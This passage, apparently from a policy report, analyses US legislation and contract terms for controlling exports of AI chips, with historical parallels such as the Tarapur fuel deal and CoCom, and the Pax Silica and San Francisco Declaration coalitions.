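| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers priority | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it |

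As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act resembled the arms-sales procedure, giving Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip licences and letting it block them by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January. A resolution blocking a licence would face a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber to override. Even after January, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

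A ban written into law is stronger than a right to object, since the president can't grant an exception the law doesn't allow. Eastland describes the ban on Blackwell chips as lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. A permanent ban would make an American refusal completely believable to Beijing, but Trump could no longer offer the chips in return for rare earths. An 18-month ban would let officials renew that offer in mid-2028.

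The Chip Security Act could help foreign buyers as well as restrict them. As introduced in 2025, it directed the Commerce Department to recommend each year how to make export controls more flexible, so that chips could reach more countries, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. A Malaysian data centre that could prove where its chips were would have a good argument for a faster licence, but its owner would have to accept that a foreign government could learn their location.

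The White House has not endorsed the three bills, but it added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). A veto therefore looks unlikely, and Congress might override one, as it did after Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020. If the chip provisions are dropped from the defence bill, they would be among the AI measures most likely to pass in the new Congress, because both parties support them (The National Law Review, *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, 2026).

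### Writing the contract

When an approval has an expiry date, as G42's does in April 2027, the supplier government can threaten simply not to renew it. But the uncertainty raises the buyer's costs, because a bank will charge more for a ten-year data centre loan if the permission to buy chips for it lasts nine months. The buyer can also gain leverage if renewal falls due when Washington needs something from it. Longer approvals with a limit on each year's deliveries would avoid a rush to buy before the deadline and keep most of the supplier's leverage.

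Automatic penalties address the doubt about whether the president would punish a buyer. The Pressler amendment was meant to work this way, but Washington imposed the penalty only once it needed Pakistan less, and the amendment left no room for partial concessions. A better penalty would be small and based on a count. For example, a buyer that can't account for 200 chips might lose 2,000 from its next shipment. Automatic penalties increase the selling government's leverage but limit its freedom to forgive, and they require an inspector both sides trust.

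Published criteria mostly raise the buyer's leverage, but they also help the supplier government's security officials, who can cite the rule when the White House wants to reward a friend. However, companies can design products that fall just outside the criteria, as Nvidia did with the 2022 chip limits. Washington could publish the security standard and its reasons for each approval, but keep its methods for detecting smugglers secret.

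Promises of continued access raise an ally's leverage and make American models easier to sell to governments that remember June 2026. But they are hard to keep, because a later Congress can change the law. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear plant for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress required countries receiving American nuclear fuel to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, but India refused. When President Jimmy Carter approved further shipments in 1980, the House voted to stop them, but the Senate let them through by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply. Washington had broken its promise, but inspections at Tarapur continued because France was willing to supply fuel on similar terms.

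A more modest promise might be more likely to last. Washington could guarantee allies 90 days' notice before cutting off a model, unless the model posed an immediate danger, and let them keep using the previous version. Washington would give up the power to surprise them, which is worth little against a friendly country.

The UAE has already accepted stricter terms for nuclear technology. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its territory. In return, it got the right to seek new terms if Washington gave another country in the Middle East a better deal. With a similar clause for chips, the UAE could ask for better terms whenever Saudi Arabia or Qatar won them. That would make each concession harder for Washington to make, but it would also give Washington a good excuse to refuse the next buyer.

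### Joint rules and Pax Silica

When supplier governments agree on terms, buyers have fewer ways around them. The Stimson Center notes that how much a state depends on its arms supplier is partly a matter of whether alternative suppliers coordinate their policies. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, where any member could veto an exception to the shared control list. Members enforced the list themselves, not always well. In the early 1980s, for example, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

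Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is much looser. It aims to secure supplies for AI, from minerals to chips, and to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it as leverage (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). By June 2026 it had 21 members, including the European Union, the UAE and Qatar (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

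On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. They promised to strengthen safeguards against the theft or illicit transfer of AI technology that could give a military or intelligence advantage, and to set up five working groups. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits them to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own export rules. The Netherlands, home of ASML, did not sign that day, but the American official in charge expected it to sign the following week, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026).

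The declaration could raise American leverage if the working groups produce common checks on customers, because a company refused chips in Singapore would then find it harder to get them in India. So far its main effect has been to bring the UAE and Qatar, which buy chips, into the governments' discussions about how to protect chips. The two states may use those discussions to argue for looser terms, but they would also be more embarrassed if caught breaking rules they had helped to write.

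Several members also control technology Washington needs, such as Japan's chipmaking tools and South Korea's memory chips, so joint rules would give them some influence over American policy too. The declaration calls for coordinated efforts against "economic coercion". Washington presumably had China's rare-earth controls in mind, but Britain could apply the same words to Washington, which suspended their technology deal to get trade concessions.

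The MATCH Act would test the partnership sooner. It gives the administration a period to negotiate with allies, then directs it to impose controls on their companies whether or not they agree. The Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version of the bill banned ASML from servicing restricted machines there, but lawmakers have softened it so that the company could ask for permission. If the Dutch government expects Washington to impose the rules anyway, it has a reason to settle early but less reason to trust the next joint pledge.
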